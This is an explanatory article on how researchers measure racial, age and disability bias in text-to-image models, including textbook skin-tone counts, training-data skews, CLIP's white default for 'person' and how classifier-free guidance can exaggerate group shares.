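# Racial, age and disability bias in text-to-image models, and the white default in generated medical pictures

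## What counts as bias in a generated picture?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. A user types "a photo of a doctor" and seconds later gets what looks like a photograph of a doctor who does not exist. The technique has spread quickly from research laboratories into chatbots. People now make 4 billion images a week with tools from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

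A picture of a person has to show a skin tone, an apparent age and a body, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Since about 2022, researchers have audited text-to-image models by generating many pictures from fixed prompts and counting who appears. Many audits have found mostly young, light-skinned people without visible disabilities. Generated medical pictures show the same tendency in the doctors, the patients and the skin on which a disease appears.

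Researchers use "bias" to mean several things. *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (Fernández de Caleya Vázquez and Garrido-Merchán, 2024) classifies it by the attribute concerned. In this taxonomy, racial bias favours or marginalises racial groups. Age bias leaves out everyone but young and middle-aged adults, or shows old people only as dependent and inactive. Disability bias includes both the absence of disabled people and a narrow view of them, in which nearly every disability affects movement. The paper illustrates each kind with one or two pictures, which make the problem clear but don't show how often it occurs. Measuring its frequency requires more precise definitions, which depend on how the models work.

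### From prompt to picture

Developers first train a model on captioned pictures. The training data for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, is well documented. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that versions 1.4 and 1.5 learned from the English-language part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion pairs of pictures and captions from the web. Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists only broad sources: the public internet, partner companies, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

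Many image models work by diffusion, and Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, give the standard account. During training the program mixes each picture with random noise:

z_t = α_t · z_0 + σ_t · ε

Here z_0 is the picture in compressed form, ε is the noise, and the weights α_t and σ_t set how much of each goes into the mixture at step t. Training adjusts a neural network until it predicts the noise well from the mixture and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network predicts to be noise. Yamamoto and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28 such steps.

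Another component, the text encoder, converts the prompt into numbers that steer every step, and a setting called guidance controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. In newer products, a large vision-language model, which handles both text and pictures, often interprets the prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) describes such systems as dominant. Some products don't use diffusion. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the image generator built into ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, which means it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it.

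A diffusion model starts from fresh random noise on every run, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Any claim about what a model draws is therefore a claim about the shares of different kinds of pictures over many runs. Those shares can change with the exact wording of the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for every pairing of an occupation with a prompt, and got mostly men with "A portrait photo of an attorney" but mostly women with "A photo of an attorney at work".

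### What the prompt leaves open

A sentence can mention a doctor without describing the doctor's appearance, but a photograph of a doctor shows a face that viewers will read as belonging to some race, skin with or without wrinkles, and a body that stands unaided or does not. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) examines this difference. Any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show, including where the light comes from and whether the people wear clothes. English grammar also lets a writer leave out a person's gender. Hutchinson and colleagues thought the description "a boss addressing workers" might well produce a masculine-looking boss, because a model is likely to rely on correlations in its training data when the description leaves a detail out.

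"A photo of a doctor" is an unspecified prompt because it names a role but no race, age, sex or disability. The program fills in the missing details as it removes the noise. In one of Yamamoto and colleagues' examples, the whole prompt was "capital letter a", and the letter came out dark green. The colour of a letter is harmless, but Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, point out that the mechanism that gives a flower its colour also gives an unspecified person a gender, an age and a race.

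Over many pictures, these details add up to a default person, the kind a model generates most often when the prompt doesn't specify one. Defaults differ from model to model. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) generated 50 pictures from the one-word prompt "person" with each of two early models. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced 70% men, while Stable Diffusion produced 66% women. At least 70% of the pictures from each model showed white people, and 76% of DALL·E 2's showed adults between 18 and 40. With only 50 pictures per model, these percentages have a sampling error of about 13 percentage points in either direction. A strong default can leave some groups almost absent. When Zaleska and colleagues needed pictures of old people from Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an experiment, general prompts produced too few, and they had to add prompts such as "a person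 with gray hair".

Hutchinson and colleagues consider two ways a model could avoid the issue. It could keep the picture as vague as the prompt, for example by showing a stick figure or someone seen from behind. Or it could return a set of pictures that covers many kinds of boss or doctor. They think the set is usually more practical, though someone then has to decide which possibilities belong in it. Some products also use prompt rewriting, a hidden step that changes the user's words before the picture is made. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT generated the prompts for that 2023 image model, so a request for just a "doctor" could reach it with details the user never typed.

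### Race, ethnicity and skin tone

Race is a social classification that sorts people by supposed ancestry and by visible features such as skin, hair and face shape. Its categories vary between countries and periods. Ethnicity refers to a shared culture, language or origin; a Latino person, for example, may be of any race. Skin tone is how light or dark the skin looks. It can vary widely within a race, and many East Asian people have skin as light as that of many white Europeans. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that "dark-skinned" has a different point of reference in Japan than in South Africa.

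OpenAI's figures from March 2025 show why it helps to count race and skin tone separately. For prompts about a single person, the GPT-4o image generator drew 67% white and 19% Black people. By skin tone, 59% were light, 29% medium, 12% dark and 0% very dark. The Black share is larger than the dark share, so some of the people counted as Black must have been counted as having medium or light skin. A count of race alone would also not have shown that the share with very dark skin was 0%.

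Audits also use different lists of races. OpenAI used seven categories, including "White", "East Asian" and "Latino", which is usually considered an ethnicity, whereas Zaleska and colleagues used four (white, black, Asian and Indian). A person counted as Middle Eastern in OpenAI's audit would have to be classified differently in the other, which changes the shares of the remaining groups.

A figure in a generated picture has no ancestry, date of birth or medical history, and it cannot report its race as a person does in a census. An auditor can record only how it looks to a human viewer or to a classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures. Careful auditors therefore refer to perceived race and perceived age. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) instructed raters to judge whether a person "would likely be perceived as" younger than 30, older than 60 or in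 between, and as having lighter, medium or darker skin. Raters could also answer that the picture gave no information, such as when no skin was visible. Relying on appearance affects disability counts most, because auditors can count only visible signs, such as a wheelchair, and will usually miss conditions such as epilepsy.

### Six kinds of bias

Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed research from 2022 to 2025 and found that researchers often used "bias" and "fairness" interchangeably. Smith and colleagues reserve "bias" for a measured skew or gap in what a model produces, and "fairness" for a stated ideal for judging that output. They divide bias into six kinds.

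Representation bias, the simplest kind, occurs when some groups appear more often than others, as when a neutral job title brings up mostly men. Stereotyping bias ties a group to a role, setting or mood that the prompt did not ask for. Smith and colleagues cite the prompt "a person stealing", which produced people with dark skin. The two can occur separately, because a set of pictures could include plenty of Black people and show all of them as poor. Stereotyping can also come entirely from pairing a prompt with a picture. Hutchinson and colleagues note that a portrait of a Black woman and the phrase "an angry person" are each harmless, but the portrait may repeat an old stereotype when it is the response to that phrase.

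Amplification bias means that the output is more skewed than the training data. Smith and colleagues give the example of engineers, with about 10% women in the generated pictures against 25% in the training pictures. They take it from Seshadri and colleagues, who used it to make almost the opposite point. For each occupation Seshadri and colleagues calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers this gives 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. But captions often state a person's gender, and they do so more when the person is unexpected: 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics had such a caption, against 30% of those of male mechanics. The test prompts contained no such words. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions also gave no gender, only about 10% showed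 women, and the amplification disappeared.

Across 62 occupations, the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 when the researchers used only training captions that resembled the prompts and gave no gender. It fell to 0.68 when they used the training captions as prompts. This suggests that the model mostly reproduced the gender balance of its training data. The study covers only gender, so the same may not hold for race or age.

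Composition bias occurs when a model draws a scene with more than one figure and puts the wrong figure in a role. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested five models on scenes that reverse a familiar pattern, such as "mouse chasing cat" and "boy feeding woman". The pictures tended to show the familiar version. On an automatic score of how well a picture matches a text, DALL·E 3's pictures averaged 68.9 for the scene in the prompt and 84.9 for the familiar version. Models that failed at "mouse chasing cat" could draw "mouse chasing boy", so rarity alone does not explain the failures. Malakouti and Kovashka suspect that the many training pictures of cats chasing mice outweigh the prompt.

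The last two kinds are easy to miss in an audit that only counts faces. Fidelity bias means a model carries out the same request less accurately for some groups. Smith and colleagues mention pictures that joined white torsos to Black limbs. Censorship bias occurs when safety filters block or alter content about certain identities. In their example, a user asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder and received a content policy warning. Because a refusal produces no picture, the audit may never count the people a filter removes.

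### Compared with what?

A count of generated pictures can show representation bias only when it is compared with a reference distribution, the population shares that the output might be expected to match. Suppose that a model, given the prompt "a photo of a doctor" 100 times, draws 60 white, 20 Asian, 10 Black and 10 Indian doctors. That is 35 more white doctors than an even split among the four groups would give, but there is no excess if the reference is a country where 60% of doctors are white.

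Zaleska and colleagues make the comparison explicit with a measure called fairness discrepancy:

FD = ‖p̄ − p‖₂

The score is the straight-line distance between the reference shares p̄ and the model's shares p. For the invented doctors above, it is √(0.35² + 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.41, if the reference is an even split. If the reference is a medical profession with the same make-up as the 100 pictures, the score is 0.

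Studies of bias compare generated pictures with a few common references. The uniform distribution gives every group the same share, whatever its size in the world. Census figures give the make-up of a whole population, usually that of one country, and labour statistics give the make-up of the people who hold a given job. Studies of amplification compare the pictures with the training data. For pictures of patients, the natural candidate is the group of people who have the disease, which may differ considerably in make-up from the general population.

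For some prompts, the right reference has no variety. OpenAI tested its models on prompts such as "The founding fathers", where a varied set of faces would be historically wrong. DALL·E 3 produced the expected people 92% of the time and the GPT-4o generator 97%. For ordinary prompts such as "a doctor", OpenAI declined to name a correct balance and instead measured variety using Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (all groups equally represented). This measure is less neutral than it looks, because giving an even split the highest score makes it the reference.

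Smith and colleagues complain that most authors adopt a target without defending it, and that few state how far a model may deviate from that target before it fails. The tolerance matters as much as the target because it also determines which results pass. In their summary of Naik and Nushi's results, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the real figures for the American workforce, and more would have passed with a wider tolerance.

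## What is normative whiteness, and was it in medical pictures before AI?

Normative whiteness is the treatment of white people as the unstated standard human, so that race needs a mention only when a person is not white. A medical textbook would show it if the chapter on the muscles of the back contained only white backs, and dark-skinned backs appeared only in a chapter on dark skin. A white majority in a country's medical textbooks is not enough to show it, because it may only reflect the country's population. The idea comes from linguistics and the study of race, and it is decades older than image models.

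### From grammar to race

In linguistics, a word is marked when it carries an extra signal that its counterpart lacks. "Lioness" has an ending that shows the animal is female, while "lion" can refer to either sex. Speakers use the unmarked word unless they have a reason not to. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, trace how scholars extended this idea from grammar to social categories, where dominant identities such as whiteness and masculinity are invisible norms and people name the others explicitly. The unmarked category can change with the role, so English speakers say "woman doctor" but "male nurse".

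Urman and colleagues also turned markedness into a measurement. They studied the prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3 (January 2025), Google's Imagen 4 (March 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 (April 2026). They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", first with no country and then for 31 combinations of language and place. A program converted each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning, and the markedness of a place c was

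M = 1 − cos(e_none, e_c)

The score is 0 when naming the place doesn't change the meaning of the rewritten prompt, and it rises as the meaning changes more. The United States had the lowest score, so it was closest to the default. Most of the other prompts were also in another language, so the score reflects both language and place. For race, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) identifies "white" as the default category in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

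Two books from the 1990s made the argument about whiteness in detail. The sociologist Ruth Frankenberg based *White Women, Race Matters* (1993) on interviews with 30 white women. According to World of Books' description, she rejected the common belief that race concerns only people who aren't white, and argued that whiteness is a specific set of cultural practices that differs from others only in being "unmarked and unnamed".

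*The matter of whiteness*, the opening chapter of Dyer's book *White* (1997), applied the argument to pictures and everyday speech. As long as nobody names white people's race, Dyer wrote, they "function as a human norm". His examples include a comedian's joke about a bloke who meets "this black geezer" and a film listing about "a cop and his black sidekick". Dyer had done this himself in an article on gay stereotypes, where he called one film character a "fashion queen" and another a "black queen". He also distinguished two facts about Western media: white people appear disproportionately often, and they appear as the ordinary case.

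Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, cite the Black feminist writer bell hooks for the point that whiteness is invisible as a norm only to white people. They write about robots, chatbots, stock pictures of AI and AI characters in films, most of which look or sound white. Normative whiteness could explain this, since a designer trying to make a machine look human may make it look white without thinking about race.

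Cave and Dihal consider that explanation insufficient. The same white-dominated industries that produced white androids also produced aliens who resemble racial stereotypes, such as Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking emperor who first appeared in the *Flash Gordon* comics in 1934. If characters were white only because nobody thought about race, the aliens should have been white too. Cave and Dihal argue that Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and therefore imagines intelligent machines as white. Their evidence is mostly well-known films and products, plus two Google image searches from April 2020. The aliens are a good counterexample to a pure default, but they don't establish that these associations are why the androids are white.

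The two explanations predict different generated pictures. A model that simply defaults to white would draw a person of unspecified race as white in any role, whereas one that associates whiteness with status would draw "a doctor" as white more often than "a person", and "a poor person" less often. Both effects could occur at once.

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, replied that an account of racial bias in AI must also consider how whiteness combines with gender and other variables. Cave and Dihal's response to Park, *Race and AI*, adds that because whiteness passes for universal humanity, white people can appear in a broad range of roles, while people of colour get a much narrower and more stereotyped range. This applies to pictures of people too, so a set of pictures can include many races and still treat one of them as the standard.

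### The white body as the medical standard

Cerdeña, Jaswaney and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Assessment of Skin Phenotype Representation in a Popular Medical Licensing Educational Resource* that textbooks often "consider White skin to be the normative". Synapsis' *Equitable representation in medical textbooks* (2023) describes "whiteness as a default or normative model" as widespread in American textbooks. An article from the University of California, San Francisco (2021) connects medical pictures with the history of photography. Modern cameras can balance light and dark skin in the same picture, but whiteness has remained the standard.

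In 2016, a panel at the annual meeting of the medical illustrators' association criticised the standard body in medical pictures, which was white, male, young, thin and able-bodied, according to CASTAC's *Representing Diverse Bodies in Medical Illustration*. The panel also pointed out that at least 70% of medical illustrators were women. The male standard therefore didn't reflect the makeup of the profession, and hiring a more varied group of illustrators may not be enough to change the pictures. The same comparison can't be made for race, because the vast majority of the association's members were white.

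### Norm or majority?

A white majority in a set of pictures may reflect normative whiteness, but establishing that would take three further observations.

One feature of normative whiteness is that pictures default to white people when an image model's prompt, or a book's chapter or caption, doesn't specify race. If white people then appear well above their share of the reference distribution, their majority in the population can't be the whole explanation. An example is a colour guide to diagnosis that The Society Pages (2010) criticised as being for white people only.

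Another sign is that people who are not white appear only when race or culture is mentioned. In a country where 40% of people are not white, about 40 of every 100 pictures with no mention of race should show someone who is not white. Under a white norm, nearly all pictures of such people would have captions that specify race or culture. Text can show the same habit. *Racism in medical education and the entanglement of contents and (con-)texts* quotes a German textbook chapter on general practice, which says the complaints of "people of different origins" "appear strange to us". The chapter assumes that "us", the doctors, does not include anyone of different origins.

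Viewers' surprise is indirect evidence of the same expectation. In 2021 a drawing of a Black foetus by the Nigerian illustrator Chidiebere Ibe went viral. Nonprofit Quarterly attributes this to how rarely Black people had seen themselves in medical illustrations.

The remaining observation is that people who aren't white are concentrated in pictures of illness, poverty or rescue, while white people appear in all kinds of pictures. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) describes such a pattern in global health imagery, with white saviours and suffering Black and brown patients, and suggests that it may come from colonial ideas of Africa. A fair comparison has to account for some diseases being more common in some populations.

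Most research on medical pictures from before AI counts who appears in them. These counts can show who appears when nobody mentions race, if researchers compare them with a suitable reference. They show little about when race is named unless researchers also code the captions.

### Race and skin tone in textbooks

In the best-known count, *Representations of race and skin tone in medical textbook imagery*, Louie and Wilkes (2018) coded 4,146 pictures by race and skin tone. The pictures came from four books assigned at top American medical schools, three on anatomy and one on how to examine patients. White people appeared in 62.5% of the pictures, Black people in 20.4% and other people of colour in 17.0%, which is close to the make-up of the American population. Skin tone was light in 74.5% of the pictures, medium in 21% and dark in only 4.5%. The Black share is larger than the dark-skinned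 share, as in OpenAI's figures for the GPT-4o generator.

The size of the shortage in textbooks depends on which skin tones count as dark. *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* (O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed, 2024) gives skin colour scores for 1,994 Americans from a 2012 election survey, on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). If scores of 8 and above count as dark, 7.8% of the sample had dark skin, and the textbooks' figure of 4.5% is a little more than half of that. If scores of 7 and above count, the sample's share rises to 14.2%, and the textbooks' figure is about a third of it. Dark skin is underrepresented under both definitions, but under the stricter one the shortage is smaller than the 4.5% figure alone might suggest.

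Averages for whole books also conceal gaps on particular topics, where Louie and Wilkes found that racial minorities were often absent from the pictures. Louie said in an interview, *Dark Skin Tones May Be Underrepresented in Medical Textbooks* (2018), that 77.7% of the pictures for six cancers showed white patients and 93.3% showed light skin. The cancer patients were whiter than the people in the books as a whole, which is the opposite of what one would expect if illness were always a marked setting. Part of the difference may reflect who gets the diseases, as skin cancer is less common among people of colour.

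Most medical pictures show a body part without a face, so skin tone is the only clue to race. Louie also thinks that where white people are already treated as the "typical" group, readers are likely to see light and even medium skin as white. The books could then seem whiter to a student than the count by race suggests.

Books about the skin have a more direct problem, because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin. *Representation of images of black skin in pediatric textbooks* found that most pictures of skin lesions in paediatric and paediatric dermatology books showed white patients. It also cites a survey of ophthalmology textbooks, in which the skin shown was 92.1% light and 7.9% dark, and a survey of rheumatology materials, in which 13.4% of the pictures showed black skin.

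### Do the pictures mirror the population?

A publisher could object that textbooks and journals show the patients their authors treat, and that many of these authors work in mostly white countries. Some evidence supports this. The four American textbooks came close to the national population by race, and the racial make-up of journal pictures varies greatly with where the pictures come from.

*A Picture of Modern Medicine*, by Massie and colleagues, found that 18% of published medical pictures showed non-white skin, ranging from 0% to 67% across regions and specialties. *Representation of skin tone*, an article about genetic counselling, adds that the pictures came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 1992 and 2017. Africa was the only region where most articles, 67%, included non-white skin. Geography clearly matters, but a third of the African articles still had no such picture.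 The makeup of Africa's population doesn't easily explain that, although the coders may have counted some North Africans as white.

Comparisons with patients are more informative than comparisons with whole populations. *The Perpetual Cycle of Racial Bias in Healthcare and Healthcare Education*, a systematic review, describes an analysis of more than 4,100 articles in plastic surgery journals, of which 22% depicted non-white people. The review compares this with their share of the world's population, 60 to 70%, and of American cosmetic surgery patients, 30%. Non-white people were underrepresented by both measures, by about 40 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second. The smaller gap is more credible because the world's population is a poor guide to who visits an American surgeon.

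The objection is weaker for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Lupus disproportionately affects racial minorities, yet the same review reports that 56.4% of the lupus pictures in rheumatology, dermatology and internal medicine resources showed light skin. The review doesn't give the share of lupus patients who have light skin, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

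Bias is harder to show in German textbooks, because most people in Germany have light skin. *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks* examined 475 pictures from ten books, using a ten-step scale of skin tones. Light skin accounted for 92.6% and medium skin for 7.4%. None of the pictures showed any of the three darkest tones. If only 1% of German patients had skin that dark, a random selection of 475 patients would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. Textbook pictures aren't a random selection, and one person may appear in several, but the small number of dark-skinned patients would not by itself explain a complete absence. The pictures also gave students less help in recognizing illness on darker skin, since 34 of the 48 kinds of clinical sign and skin disease appeared only on light skin.

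Patients of colour are also scarce in new medical photographs, so publishers' reprinting of old ones can't fully explain the shortage. Doctors had to take new pictures of COVID-19's effects on the skin because the disease was new in 2020, but *Standing up for representation in undergraduate medical education curricula* notes that few of the published ones showed patients of colour. Collections made for computer analysis have a similar shortage. According to Dermatology Times' *Visual racism and racial bias persist in dermoscopy imaging*, fewer than 5% of the pictures in HAM10000, a database of magnified skin images, came from patients with darker skin types.

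Published medical pictures therefore showed too little dark skin before image models could have learned from them. But the models may have done more than copy this shortage, because O'Malley and colleagues describe the gap in published works as similar to the one in their generated pictures of psoriasis, but less dramatic.

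## How does a model come to have a default person?

An image model can acquire a default person without anyone programming one in. The training pictures show some kinds of people more often than others, the captions describe those people unevenly, and later steps can strengthen or weaken the skew. Researchers have measured several of these causes in early versions of Stable Diffusion, because the training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are public.

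### The people in the training pictures

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The set is a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data. Three vision-language models labelled a sample, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels all three agreed on, then used it to label everyone else.

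About 28% of the people in the pictures appeared white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people, and white people made up at least 56% of the rest. Men made up 42% of everyone pictured and women 35%.

The racial shares are approximate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's race labels agreed with human labels at 0.64, and two human labellers agreed with each other at 0.65. People often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, so the labels do not separate those groups clearly.

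The groups also appeared in different contexts. Relative to their share of the whole set, Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often in pictures with words about crime in their captions, Black people about one and a half times as often, and white people 22% less often. Girrbach and colleagues also identified the topics most typical of each group. Those for white people included men's health, ageing and pregnancy, while those for Black people included injury, poverty and hunger. A model trained on such data could plausibly draw a white person for a general health topic and a Black person for a picture of deprivation. But some of the topics for white people were less universal, such as ice hockey and surfing.

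Age is skewed as well. In the web pictures studied in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), "adult" and "young" were the most common age classes.

Girrbach and colleagues tested how well training data predict a model's output by generating pictures for thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions contained the word. The training share accounted for 64% of the variation between words in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4, both from 2022. A model could follow the ranking of the words closely and still exaggerate the imbalance for every word, so these figures don't show how much of the bias the data caused. The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

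### What captions leave unsaid

Captions determine which words the model connects with which people. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, examined COCO, a widely used set of photographs with five human-written captions each. Caption writers mentioned race 0.03% of the time for people who appeared white and 0.54% of the time for people who appeared Black, 18 times as often. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race.

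The habit isn't limited to English. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), Dutch and German writers also mentioned race mainly for people who were not white, and usually mentioned whiteness only to contrast two people in the same picture. One explanation is that people report what seems unusual to them and omit what they take for granted. Another is that writers have to describe every picture, so they may mention skin colour when a dull photograph gives them little else to describe.

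A model's default could be whiter than its training data if captions name race more often for people who aren't white. Suppose a training set has 75 pictures of white doctors and 25 of Black doctors, and the captions name race for 15 of the Black doctors and none of the white ones. Of the 85 pictures whose captions say "doctor" without naming race, 88% show a white person. A prompt that doesn't mention race resembles those captions, so the model would draw white doctors about 88% of the time.

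The size of this effect depends on how often captions name race. At COCO's rate, nearly all the Black doctors would also have a plain "doctor" caption, and the white share would stay at about 75%. Uneven naming can therefore explain much of a white default only if web captions name race far more often than COCO's do. Web captions do name gender often. Seshadri and colleagues found explicit gender words in 59.5% of the occupation captions from Stable Diffusion's training data.

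### How the text encoder treats "a person"

The prompt goes first to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP converts a picture or a text into a list of numbers, and training made the list for a picture similar to the list for its caption.

Wolfe and Caliskan (*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, 2022) used this similarity to test which faces CLIP matches with plain "person". They drew equal numbers of faces per group from FairFace, a set of 86,744 photographs that human raters sorted into seven races or ethnicities. For each face, CLIP ranked the caption "a photo of a person" against seven captions that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". The neutral caption came first for 47.9% of white faces. It came first for less than 17% of faces in every other group, and for less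 than 1.5% of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces.

The researchers found similar patterns for age and gender when they replaced the race captions with captions for those attributes. The neutral caption matched better than every age caption for 57.9% of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under 10. It matched better than the gender captions for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. The age results also differed by gender: among people in their fifties, the neutral caption matched better than the age captions for 47.4% of men but only 25.3% of women. CLIP's closest match for an unspecified "person" was thus a white man between about 20 and 60.

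Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) found the same racial default in CLIP by blending men's faces from Black to white in steps of 5%. The match with the label "Black" changed along the series, while the matches with "White" and "person" stayed almost level and almost equal. If CLIP treated the two races alike, the match with "White" should have risen as the faces became whiter.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* later found a weaker result when it compared the neutral caption only with the caption that named the person's own race. The neutral caption was the better match for 51%, 54% and 33% of white people in three sets of faces. The strength of the default depends on the photographs, although in two of the sets the neutral caption fit better much less often for the other groups.

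These experiments tested how CLIP labels pictures, whereas Stable Diffusion uses CLIP only to read the prompt. CLIP may place white faces close to the word "person" without that word steering the network towards a white face. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes an experiment by Wolfe and Caliskan that gives more direct evidence. Image generators steered by CLIP sometimes lightened the skin in a starting picture of a Black person when the prompt mentioned a national identity. Other models read the prompt with the language model T5 or with a large vision-language model, so the results for CLIP may not apply to them.

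### How guidance exaggerates a difference

Guidance then sets how strongly the prompt steers the removal of noise. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method that most diffusion models use. During training, developers delete the caption from a random share of the examples, so the network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. To make a picture, the program computes both predictions and combines them. In the notation of Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the combination is

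e = e(none) + w[e(prompt) − e(none)]

Here e(prompt) is the noise predicted with the prompt, e(none) is the noise predicted without it, and w is the guidance scale. The difference in square brackets is what the prompt contributes. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the program uses the ordinary prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's contribution. (Ho and Salimans define w differently, so their values are lower by 1.) Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual pictures but reduced the variety among them. Developers generally accept this trade-off. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists default scales of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

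An idealised calculation shows how this could turn a moderate majority into a near-monopoly. In theory, guidance makes the probability of a picture x proportional to

p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w

The first term is how common the picture is without any prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits it. Suppose that groups A and B are equally common overall and that the prompt "a doctor" fits them 7 to 3. The odds of drawing A rather than B are then (7/3)^w, so raising w increases group A's share without any change in the training data. At w = 1 the odds are 7 to 3, and 70% of the doctors belong to group A. At w = 3 the odds are about 12.7 to 1, or 93%, and at w = 7.5 they are about 575 to 1, or more than 99%.

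The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are equally common overall. If group A makes up 70% of people both with and without the prompt, guidance leaves its share at 70%. If group A makes up 80% of people without a prompt and 70% with the prompt "a doctor", the same formula lowers its share to 44% at w = 3. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from no prompt, which can reduce a majority's share. It may therefore do little to create a white default for "a person" if that prompt and an empty one produce similar shares of white people.

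Kim and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism for gender. They generated faces for 25 occupations at low and high guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 klein. In FLUX.2 klein, stronger guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of the tests of mostly male occupations but in 39.6% of the tests of mostly female ones. The turning point, where guidance left the balance unchanged, was 63% women rather than 50%. They attribute this to an empty prompt that leans towards women, which makes most occupations look male by comparison. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men, the turning point moved to 50%.

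The measured effects are substantial but smaller than in the worked example. Across 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2 klein's pictures varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points as the scale went from 1 to 5. The corresponding figure for race, with four groups, was 20.2 points in Stable Diffusion 3 between scales of 1.5 and 7.5. Most of the change occurred at the low end of the scale, as in the example, where the share rises by 23 points between w = 1 and w = 3 and by only 7 after that.

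Sampling only approximates the formula in practice because the program applies guidance separately at every level of noise. Each step sharpens a noisy distribution, but the steps together don't lead to the idealised distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of two common sampling methods produces that distribution.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed guidance in a simplified model where the pictures that fit a prompt form several clusters. They found that guidance exaggerates each cluster's distinctive features and also pulls the pictures towards the one that the network would produce if it started with no noise. This pull has a mathematical limit, and they observed a limited loss of variety in large image models too. Strong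 guidance should therefore make a minority type of picture rarer without necessarily eliminating it.

A model's default person also depends partly on other sampling settings. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained model fixed and changed only how it generated pictures, for example by injecting extra randomness between steps. Bias rose or fell depending on the settings.

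### How much amplification is real?

If guidance exaggerates differences, a model's output should be more skewed than its training data. Whether it appears so depends on what the output is compared with. Roos and colleagues warn that studies often report "amplification" after comparing pictures with labour statistics. That comparison can't show whether the model exaggerated its training data or merely copied it.

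Seshadri and colleagues call their result an amplification paradox, because a model that learns to match its data should not exaggerate them. The apparent gender amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points, and about two thirds of it came from comparing captions and prompts that differed. Leaving out captions that stated a person's gender reduced the figure to 8.66 points, keeping only the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35.

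Some of those differences arise because a word can have more than one meaning. Training captions with "president" included the presidents of companies, a business association and a cricket board, but the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" produced mostly heads of state, often American ones. Comparing these images with all the "president" captions would wrongly attribute to the model a difference between two kinds of president.

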